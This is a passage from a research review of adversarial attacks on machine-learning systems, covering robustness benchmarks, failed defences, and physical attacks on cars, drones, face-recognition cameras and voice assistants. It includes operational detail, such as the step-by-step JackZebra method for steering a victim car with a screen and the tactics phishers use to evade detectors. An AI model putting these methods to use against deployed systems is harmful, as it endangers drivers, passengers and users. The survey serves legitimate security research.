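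Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate an ordinary model would be on the same images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports this for 186 models listed on RobustBench. The first three columns of figures below compare the most robust model in each category with the best ordinary one. The last two give the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, across all the robust models in the category.

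| Pictures and budget | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, attacked | Best ordinary model, clean | Average loss against best ordinary model | Average loss against similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
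| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The ImageNet attacker can alter images only half as much as usual, so the 62% result there is less impressive than a comparison with the CIFAR-10 figure suggests. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model mislabels 6.4% of unaltered pictures, about thirteen times as many as the best ordinary model, which mislabels 0.5%.

The two measures of lost accuracy suit different purposes. Someone choosing a model cares about the best one available, whatever its design. A researcher measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself should compare models with the same architecture, because many robust models use older designs. Bunzel found an exact match for only about half of the models and used a related architecture for most of the rest. With exact matches alone, the average loss ranged from 4 to 14 points.

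Those losses have shrunk, with the average accuracy of robust ImageNet models on unaltered pictures rising from 62.6% for the models of 2019 to 77.4% for those of 2024. Robust accuracy has improved more slowly since the early years. The top CIFAR-10 score rose from about 66% in late 2020 to about 71% in 2023 and 75% in 2024. Bunzel found no more recent model on RobustBench. Work on defences has continued elsewhere, as *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) shows, but the ranking gives no evidence of a jump in robust accuracy.

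Raff and colleagues' cost formula can show what these scores mean for a buyer. Their version assumed that a robust model handles attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones, which no model in the table does. If r is the measured robust accuracy, and the ordinary model fails under every attack, the robust model is the cheaper choice when

cₐ · p · r > cₙ · (1 − p) · z

where p is the share of inputs that are attacks, z is the clean accuracy lost, and cₐ and cₙ are the costs of a successful attack and an everyday mistake. With equal costs, the best CIFAR-10 model pays off only if more than 7% of inputs are attacks, and the best ImageNet model only above 16%. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an everyday mistake, the thresholds fall to about 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 500.

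Robust accuracy of 75% is weak protection against an attacker who can choose the picture, because a white-box attacker can try many pictures in private and submit only one that works. It protects better when the attacker must use a particular picture, such as a photograph that a moderation system has to block.

### How far more computing power would go

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how robust CIFAR-10 networks could become. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss under attack:

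loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments, and B and E also depend on the quality of the pictures. Larger networks shrink the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither reduces E.

According to the formula, earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about one percentage point more than the previous best method had achieved with 267 million parameters and the same amount of computation. Their largest network reached 73.7%, a record at the time.

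The same formula predicts a ceiling of about 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting close to it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The exact figure deserves little confidence. The largest network tested took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times more computation, and it assumes that nobody finds a better training method. The estimate is much more reliable as evidence that scaling up the 2024 method is a poor way to make further progress.

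Training with less computation sacrifices some robustness. Fast adversarial training attacks each picture with one step instead of ten, but the network can suddenly lose its resistance to stronger attacks partway through training, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the basic method failed this way in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs succeeded, and a small network averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Only a multi-step method that needed several times as much computation did better in the comparison.

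### Why 100% is the wrong target

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether people could do better than the predicted ceiling. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of those pictures and averaged about 64% correct. If people labelled all the other 7,371 correctly, human accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.5%.

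Some of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels, including one of a horse that had come to look like something else. The researchers added GPT-4 as a fourth judge and counted a picture as valid if two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

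| | All attacked pictures | Valid pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| People (estimate) | 90.5% | 96.5% |

The usual CIFAR-10 test therefore counts some reasonable answers as errors, and a network that scored 100% would have to report objects that people can't see. CIFAR-10 pictures have only 32 pixels on each side, so a change of 8/255 to every value can sometimes redraw the object. But most of the failures are real errors. The network mislabelled 1,902 valid pictures, and it trails people by about 17 points whichever set one uses.

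The human figures are rough because they come from three researchers who knew the purpose of the study, a small and unusual sample. The attack also targeted the network, so people might do worse against an attack designed for them. The match between the human score and the predicted ceiling could also be partly luck. But the problem with the test is likely to grow as networks improve, because more of the remaining "errors" may be pictures that have really changed. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones.

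### Larger models and more data without adversarial training

Most developers enlarge their models and datasets anyway, so if size improved robustness, they would gain it with little extra work. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks visibly altered the images and required no knowledge of the model. They included colour shifts, overlaid patterns of shapes, blur and other damage, and changes of artistic style.

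Models trained on ten times as much data had an attack success rate 3.2 points lower on average, and models with ten times as many parameters had one 13.4 points lower. Large models usually have large datasets too, so the researchers also fitted both factors together. This reduced the effect of data to 0.46 points but the effect of model size only to 12.5. The quality of the data seemed to matter more than the amount. DINOv2-G, which was trained on 142 million selected pictures, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%, slightly below that of models trained on about 155 times as many.

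These results cover crude alterations but not gradient attacks, as Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge. A model can classify blurred or oddly coloured pictures well and still fail completely when an attacker computes the worst small change. Larger models probably do help against attackers who only crop, recolour or cover a picture, but people still did better. Six volunteers averaged more than 93% on pictures under the heaviest overlay, and even the best model in that comparison got wrong about 13% of the pictures that people got right.

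### Defences that failed under stronger attacks

Purification with a diffusion model, which adds noise to an input and then removes it, looks like a weaker alternative to adversarial training than it once did. The original version, DiffPure, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later measurement of 45.83%.

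In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) then lowered it much further, to below 17.19%. Purification passes a picture through a large network many times, and keeping every step in memory to compute the gradient is impractical. Earlier researchers had therefore approximated the gradient or used software that recomputed the steps slightly wrongly. Kassis and colleagues corrected this and averaged the gradient over as many as 128 random purifications.

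The other fault was purifying each attacked picture only once. The noise is random, so the same picture may fail on one try and succeed on the next. If it succeeds one time in five, an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed. That rule is fair for a spam filter that accepts unlimited attempts but harsh for a system that locks a user out after the first. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies restored some of the protection.

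An attack that changes neighbouring pixels together in smooth patterns, which the diffusion model does not remove, finally defeated the vote as well and brought robust accuracy to about zero. It limits how different the picture looks instead of how much each pixel changes, so its result isn't directly comparable with the usual scores. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for two standard purifiers under the same attack and a much better result for the new purifier it proposes. Since attacks eventually defeated DiffPure, the new purifier needs testing by people who want to break it.

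A group including Carlini soon reported an attack that reduced the robust accuracy of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution ensemble almost to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found a mistake in that attack. It ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's result instead of the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the error and repeated the test with a second group. Their corrected paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, gives these results for versions trained with the defence's public code. Each row from the fourth onward adds to the attack above it.

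| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, other settings and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack improved most when it was built without CrossMax, the rule that combines the layers' predictions. CrossMax had masked the gradient, and perturbations built without it still worked after it was restored. The test used only 100 images, so the final figures could be off by several points, but AutoAttack alone had clearly missed most of the weakness.

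Fort reports a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, which is compatible with 14% for the public version. Fort also argues that some successful attacks really change what a picture shows. At a lecture, most of the audience took an attacked picture of a house for a road, as the model did. This is weak evidence, because the audience saw only two pictures and chose from a short list of answers, but Bartoldson and colleagues found the same thing in a larger sample.

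In the corrected paper, the attackers write that all defences supported only by experiments have eventually failed, except those based on adversarial training. They add that breaking a defence now takes patient use of known methods rather than new ideas. The AI agents that Carlini and colleagues tested on published defences are well suited to this work, so designers can now expect a serious attack sooner and at lower cost.

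Scores for adversarial training have fallen too, though by much less. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that was more effective than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models, and work by Li and colleagues showing that TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some settings. The top score in the ranking, 75%, is therefore probably a little too high, but the same score from a new kind of defence would deserve far more suspicion.

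### Changes that training did not cover

Adversarial training protects mainly against the changes it includes. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained a standard network on pictures covered with patterns of coloured shapes. The retrained network was robust to rotated patterns and to patterns of other shapes and sizes, but not to the same patterns in colours absent from its training.

Larger comparisons show the same problem. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could use the most effective attack on each model, accuracy was worse than random guessing. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, accuracy under the worst kind of change was 23.5 points below the average over all kinds, a gap that a single score at 8/255 does not show.

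### Whether more capable systems are harder to fool

KataGo, an open-source program, plays Go better than any human, but its skill did not make it robust. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that learned to beat KataGo by drawing it into building a ring-shaped group of stones, which it then failed to defend from capture. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions before each move. One of the researchers learned the technique and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

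KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training, adding positions from the attacks to the program's training games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result and found that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers added positions from that attack too, but another attacker, using a larger, oblong ring, won 56% against the May 2024 version. Neither did as well as the original attack had against an undefended KataGo, so the training made attacks harder but did not remove the flaw.

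The attacks on KataGo show that a system good enough to beat every expert can still fail in situations that an opponent seeks out. KataGo lost in positions that people can easily play correctly. These results don't show how robust an image model will be, because an attacker in Go chooses legal moves instead of perturbing pixels.

The 2026 tests of leading multimodal models described earlier are less clear. One attack worked far less often on GPT-5.4 than on the older and less capable GPT-4o, but somewhat more often on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6. The researchers built the attack on public encoders, so OpenAI's newer model may be more robust, or its encoder may just have less in common with the public ones. Outsiders can't determine which, because they would need an attack that uses the model's own parameters, which they don't have.

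### What would show real progress

A gain of another percentage point or two on RobustBench would be weak evidence of progress, since some of the remaining errors are on pictures that people also get wrong. A convincing result on CIFAR-10 would be a network that correctly labels about 96% of valid attacked pictures, the estimated human rate, and whose accuracy on unaltered pictures is within about a percentage point of the best ordinary network's. The network would also have to resist recolouring, overlays and smooth patterns that its designers had left out of training.

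The designers should then publish the parameters and let other teams attack the network for a year or more, using both AI agents and methods built for that defence. Each team would save its altered pictures so that someone else could check them against the limit. That check would have caught the error in the first attack on the multi-resolution ensemble. If the score fell by only two or three points in that time, it would be stronger evidence of robustness than any defence outside adversarial training has produced so far.

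CIFAR-10 is a small problem, though, and success there might not carry over to larger ones. A white-box test of the vision encoder in a leading commercial model would be more useful evidence about products. A developer could arrange one under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the scores for the new model and the one it replaced.

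## Whether attacks work on products in use

Most of the attacks described so far fed altered numbers straight into a model. An attacker who targets a product often has to go through a camera or a microphone, and the rest of the product may correct or ignore the model's mistake. Results of tests on products have varied widely. Most attacks on traffic signs failed against commercial cars, but one group used a patterned umbrella to draw all three commercial drones it tested closer.

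### What changes between the computer and the camera

A digital perturbation specifies an exact value for every pixel. A printer can reproduce only some colours, sun and shadow alter them, and the camera captures the print at an angle and blurs small details together. A fine pattern that works up close may also disappear further away, because it covers fewer pixels in the image. With a camera focal length of 1,000 pixels, for example, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide is about 150 pixels across from 5 metres away, but only 25 from 30 metres.

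Attackers prepare for this by optimising one pattern over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation:

min over p of the average, over scenes x and transformations t, of L(θ, t(x, p), y′)

Here p is the pattern, y′ is the answer the attacker wants, and each t places the pattern in the scene at a particular size, angle and brightness. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on car vision systems, describes a physical stop sign designed this way that an object detector consistently mistook for something else.

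The simulated views used to design an attack have to be accurate. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested patches on the road in a driving simulator. A patch designed to allow for differences in lighting and colour stopped the car, while one without this allowance had no effect.

Some attacks use light instead of print. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read the sign as 80 km/h. Another, called GhostStripe, used flickering LEDs. Because many cameras record a picture row by row, the flicker left stripes across the sign in the picture, but people at the scene could not see them. A third used reflective patches that look harmless by day and fool the classifier only when a car's headlights shine on them.

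Someone who uploads pictures to a website avoids these problems, but the pictures usually have to survive compression. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) used four black-box attacks to make a classifier label cats as dogs, then saved the pictures as JPEGs. They counted a picture as surviving if the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05. The best method's survival rate was 18.7%, and two of the others had rates of 2% or less. That standard is strict, since 89% of the best method's pictures lost less than 0.3. But the method stops searching once confidence passes 50%, so even a small loss can restore the right label. An attacker could search for longer or include compression in the search, as in the tests on shopping agents.

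Limits on queries also force attackers to compromise between using few queries and avoiding detection. The Square Attack, one of the two attacks that needed the fewest queries, left such distinctive traces that a simple detector caught 91% of the pictures it produced.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test on products, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from popular US brands, that recognise signs with a camera and show them to the driver. One car recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which made five functions to attack.

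The group chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use printed stickers to hide a sign from a detector. None of the attacks had public code, so the group rebuilt them and checked them against the original results. They built each attack on two public detectors because they had no access to the cars' own models. Testing five functions against three attacks, each built on two detectors, gave 30 combinations.

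The researchers drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, three times for each combination. An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car displayed the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Success against unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
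|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect in any run. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, though that car still recognised altered speed limit signs. The original success rates did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, and its inventors had reported fooling a commercial vehicle, but it failed on every car.

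The group estimates that its results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, one of which the group did not test, and a brand's other models may use different software. Three runs are also few, because an attack that works half the time would fail all three one time in eight.

The slow speed probably helped the cars resist the attack. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so its camera takes far more images in which the attack can fail.

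### How storing a sign changes the odds

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the failures. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, covered the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past it. Three of the four cars treated the sign as present until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for at most about three seconds after the detector loses it.

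To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. A fake sign has to work only once. If there are m independent moments and the attack works at each with probability x, then

success in hiding a sign = xᵐ

success in faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

Suppose there are 30 such moments. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment succeeds overall with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A fake sign with a 10% chance of working at each moment succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

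| Attack | Success at each moment | Overall, 5 moments | Overall, 30 moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a real sign | 90% | 59% | 4% |
| Hide a real sign | 99% | 95% | 74% |
| Show a fake sign | 10% | 41% | 96% |
| Show a fake sign | 1% | 5% | 26% |

The number of moments to count depends on how long a sign must be in view before the car stores it. The experiments showed only that one second is enough. At normal speeds, a sign is in view for at least two to five seconds, which gives two to five moments. If a tenth of a second is enough, a sign in view for three seconds gives 30 moments.

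Results at successive moments are not independent, because pictures taken a tenth of a second apart look nearly the same. If an attack worked either at every moment or at none, hiding a sign would succeed 90% of the time and faking one 10%, the same as at a single moment. The actual rates lie between these and the rates for independent moments. A manufacturer can also require the car to detect a sign several times before storing it, which would make faking signs harder and hiding them easier.

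Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to attacks on public detectors whose parameters the attacker knew. RP2 hid a stop sign in 57% of frames on average, but its estimated overall success was only 6.6%. It worked in all frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres, so a car that stored signs would almost certainly detect this one in time. Frame by frame, SIB's hiding version worked about three times as often as its fake sign, but its estimated overall success was lower, at 45% against 88%.

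The group never showed the cars a fake sign, so that prediction remains untested on products. Storage can't explain all the failures, because the one car that did not store signs resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled did store them. Differences between the cars' models and the public detectors must also have contributed.

### Rules that overrule the model

A self-driving car has other software between the vision model and the wheels. Wong and colleagues attacked three complete driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the simulator CARLA. All three had competed in a public contest. The attacker knew the parameters of each program's vision model but had no access to anything else, and designed a separate adversarial patch for each program.

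Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three, but those meant to steer it failed at first, even though they fooled the models. On a straight road, for instance, TCP's model predicted a left turn into the opposing lane, but the car kept going straight.

Two components blocked the steering attacks. TCP and NEAT follow a list of GPS points along the route, and if the model's planned path points too far away from the next one, a rule uses the direction of that point instead. A PID controller, which is standard control software, then converts the path into steering commands and can smooth out brief errors. When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the patch steered the car out of its lane. Switching off NEAT's rules was not enough, probably because of its controller. The researchers calculate that GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the locations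 in the simulated town.

The GPS rule checks the car's direction but not whether it has a reason to stop, which probably explains why the stopping patches worked. A rule to override unexpected braking would be hard to write, because a car must be able to brake for hazards that aren't on its map, such as a child in the road. An unnecessary stop is often less dangerous than a wrong turn, but it can cause a collision on a fast road or leave the passengers within reach of someone waiting to attack them.

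### A screen on the car in front

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, got much further with steering. Their attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the car. The attack, called JackZebra, works as follows:

1. Before the drive, compute a patch for each of five steering angles, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right, and make each one work in difficult backgrounds and with altered GPS signals.
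2. During the drive, watch the victim through a rear-facing camera and estimate how far it has strayed from the attacker's route.
3. Display the patch that best corrects the difference. If the victim does not turn enough, switch to a stronger patch.
4. Turn the screen off at red lights and stop signs, so that the victim obeys them as usual.

In the CARLA driving simulator, the attack brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of two driving programs. For one of them, TCP, the attack succeeded on all 13 routes with one intersection but on only 10 of 13 with three.

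The result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that TCP's rules block steering attacks, but the two groups used different versions of TCP. A screen that stays in view and responds to the victim is also much more powerful than a fixed patch on the road, and at an intersection the attacker only has to change which of several valid roads the car takes. Rules that stopped a fixed patch may therefore not stop an attacker who can keep changing the displayed image.

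The attack failed in three of 14 combinations of weather and light, because heavy rain blurred the patch and low sun changed its colours. The attacker also needed the victim's model or a closely related one. Patches built on one version of TCP worked on two others with a somewhat different design, but that is weak evidence that they would work on a company's private model. The physical test used a small hobby car indoors, with a phone as the screen. The car was programmed to drive straight, but it steered about 20 degrees left on average when the phone showed the "left" patch.

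In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) likewise made small research cars steer off course by projecting false lane lines onto the floor. The cars relied on a single camera and had no special defences, so the result is weak evidence about commercial vehicles.

### Stripes that change the apparent distance

Many robots and some vehicles judge distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. A nearby object shifts more than a distant one:

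distance = focal length × gap between cameras / shift

If two cameras have a focal length of 1,000 pixels and sit 0.3 metres apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between their images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 20 or 40 pixels lines them up equally well. The software may then calculate a distance of 15 metres or 7.5 metres.

A team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026). The pattern made part of the vehicle seem close enough to the one behind to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They tested the attack in simulation and with a real vehicle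 at a closed facility, which is stronger evidence than simulation alone but doesn't show how often the attack would work in traffic.

This attack requires neither gradients nor knowledge of a model's parameters, so keeping the model secret offers little protection. The same error can also occur without an attacker, for example when a car approaches a fence with regular bars, so manufacturers have a reason to fix it even if they expect no attacks. The team changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to these patterns.

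A repeated pattern does not always make a patch effective. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that a printed patch with a simply repeated pattern hardly changed the calculated distance, which was 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. The paper therefore optimises the gaps between the repeated parts. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also lists repeated blocks among the features that make a patch effective, along with hollow shapes and sharp detail. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), a texture covering a simulated person made the figure blend into the background of the distance map, so a car that used only such a map might not brake.

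### Extra sensors and tracking

A second kind of sensor can expose such errors. LiDAR measures distance by timing laser pulses, so stripes that confuse a pair of cameras should not affect it in the same way. An attacker then has to fool both sensors consistently. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that adds false laser returns that agree with the camera image. It was tested on five models that combine cameras with LiDAR. Extra sensors therefore don't remove the risk, but sending false laser returns takes more skill and equipment than printing a poster.

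Tracking helps for a similar reason to storing signs, since a car that is already tracking an object can tolerate a few missed detections. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on a complete driving system.

Attackers can also exploit tracking. Some camera drones follow a person by drawing a box around them in the picture and flying so that the box stays the same size. When the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone moves closer. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed an umbrella with a pattern that makes the tracking model draw too small a box. The pattern keeps the box small even as the drone approaches, so the drone continues to move closer.

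The umbrella worked every time on a drone the group had built, using a model whose parameters it knew. The group then tested three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1, without access to their models. The umbrella drew in all three, and the demonstrations ended with the drones captured or crashed, so the attack worked on complete commercial systems. These drones relied on one camera and one tracker to control their distance, and apparently had no independent check that stopped them coming too close.

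### Face-recognition cameras

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) attacked a commercial face-recognition camera with patterns displayed on a phone screen, which avoids the colour errors of printing and can show finer detail. The researchers made the patterns using three public face-recognition models, and each volunteer held the phone near their mouth.

The camera failed to recognise the volunteer in 56% of trials with one version and 48% with another. Earlier patches, shown on the same phone, caused failures in 24% to 28% of trials. The camera still recognised volunteers when the phone showed a plain screen or a random pattern, so the phone covering part of the face did not by itself explain the failures. Each method had 125 trials but only five volunteers, so results for other faces could differ a lot.

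The attack stops the camera from recognising an enrolled person. At a locked door, that would only keep the volunteer out. It could help someone avoid being matched to a watch list, though a mask or scarf might do the same. Impersonating someone else is more useful to an attacker, but it is generally harder, as other targeted attacks are, and this experiment did not attempt it.

Many face recognition systems also check that the camera is seeing a live person, not a photograph. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes a physical attack that, without access to the models, fooled such a check more than 96% of the time and the whole recognition process 88% of the time. In a survey for the same paper, visible attacks that are easy to carry out ranked as a greater threat to commercial systems than invisible ones, which supports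 the sceptics' view of what attackers need.

### Speech played through the air

The first attacks on DeepSpeech failed when Carlini and Wagner played them through a loudspeaker. A small loudspeaker weakens some frequencies, and echoes from walls and furniture overlap with the direct sound. The recogniser may also start dividing the recording into frames at a slightly different moment than the attacker assumed.

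Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, simulated all three effects while searching for a perturbation. The search used more than 700 virtual rooms, with the walls, loudspeaker and microphone in different positions, to find one sound that worked in all of them. Protopopov then played the sound ten times through a portable speaker to a laptop, and the recogniser returned exactly the chosen phrase four times. A sound made without the simulated rooms never produced the exact phrase, and the recogniser got 87% of the words wrong, compared with 9% for the full method.

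The search also penalised sounds that a listener would notice. Surprisingly, this raised success from zero to 40%, although part of the gain may have come from running the search for eleven and a half hours instead of one. People still heard the result as noise. The attacker also knew the model's parameters, which, for a commercial assistant, only the company knows.

It is easier to make a speech recogniser get the words wrong than to make it produce words the attacker has chosen. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which aimed to protect speakers' privacy, played altered speech from a laptop to phones running commercial voice assistants. On average, Google Assistant failed to transcribe the speech correctly 73% of the time, and Apple's Siri failed 93% of the time. The test used ten clips per method and included distances as short as 10 centimetres, so it doesn't show what would happen across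 a room.

A hidden command would be more dangerous, because it could make a voice assistant act. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an attack on commercial voice-controlled devices that requires no prior queries to them. Protopopov lists it among the attacks that have worked through the air, but considers none of them truly imperceptible. Audible noise matters less if the room is empty or the noise passes for part of a song.

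### Tests on current products

For driver-assistance cars, the most useful step would be to repeat the traffic-sign study on 2026 models at road speeds on a closed track. The testers should show fake signs as well as hide real ones, because the formulas predict the most danger from fakes. They also need more runs. If an attack failed 30 times in a row, they could say with 95% confidence that it works less than about 10% of the time, and 300 failures would lower that limit to about 1%. If fake signs rarely worked in these tests, the cars must have some protection that the formulas leave out.

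Driverless taxis need a separate test, because their software acts on what it detects instead of displaying it to a driver. An operator could let outside researchers test a taxi on a track against a striped panel and a car with a rear screen, with every sensor, map and rule switched on. The researchers should measure whether the taxi brakes or changes its route, and repeat each run with an ordinary advertisement of the same size, since any unusual object might make the taxi slow down. If attackers could divert the taxi without access to its model, that would be strong evidence that the simulator results hold for real taxis. If only attackers with the operator's model succeeded, keeping that model secret would provide much of the protection.

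The decisive test for face recognition is impersonating someone at a working door lock or payment terminal, with its live-person check on and dozens of volunteers taking part. For voice assistants, it is playing a command from several metres away in furnished rooms, with people present who don't know about the test, and later asking them what they heard. In both cases, researchers should fix the number of attempts in advance and publish the failures as well as the successes, because the success rate can't be calculated from successful attempts alone.

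## Whether attackers use crafted inputs

Researchers ran all the product tests described so far and decided what to attack and how often. The argument that risk grows with deployment also depends on people with a motive to attack models doing so more as machine learning spreads. Such people have attacked classifiers since the first spam filters. In the best-documented cases, they disguise what they are sending or try variations until one gets through. None of the incident collections discussed below describes a confirmed case of a criminal or a hostile state computing a perturbation from a model's gradient. Nobody has reliably measured whether attacks per deployed system are rising.

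### Phishing pages that confused a detector

In the most detailed study of real attackers' inputs, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the logs of a commercial product that detects phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The product runs several image classifiers on each page, for instance to recognise logos and login forms. It blocks or allows the page according to a confidence score, and sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

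In July 2022 the product analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 that imitated the 40 most commonly targeted websites. Two of the researchers searched screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after looking at 4,600 screenshots. The other pages were just unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

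| Tactic | Pages, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlaid or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The figures add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. Many of the tactics stop software from reading text in a picture, which phishers have been doing for decades. None requires knowledge of the model. Phishers also got very little feedback, since they could learn how the product had classified their page only by subscribing and waiting to see whether the page appeared on its blocklist.

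The study probably missed the most successful attacks. It covered only pages that left the product uncertain, whereas a strong adversarial input makes a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. If the classifiers had confidently passed a phishing page as harmless, no analyst would have seen it. The results are good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but they only weakly support the claim that phishers use nothing else. Apruzzese and colleagues have published the 100 screenshots, so other researchers can check how the team classified them.

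A 2021 contest showed that experts can evade phishing detectors without using gradients. Contestants altered the code of ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. They could not inspect the detectors, but each one returned a probability that the page was phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to train copies of the detectors, but that would have taken too many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of web code instead. They needed only 320 queries but finished on day 42, partly because they waited to see how their rivals did. The third-placed contestant, working alone, finished on day 12 with 608 queries.

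### What practitioners report

Surveys can pick up attacks that never become public. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether they had seen anyone circumvent their AI systems. Twenty-four, or 17.3%, said yes, and their descriptions varied widely:

- Nine gave too little detail to tell what had happened.
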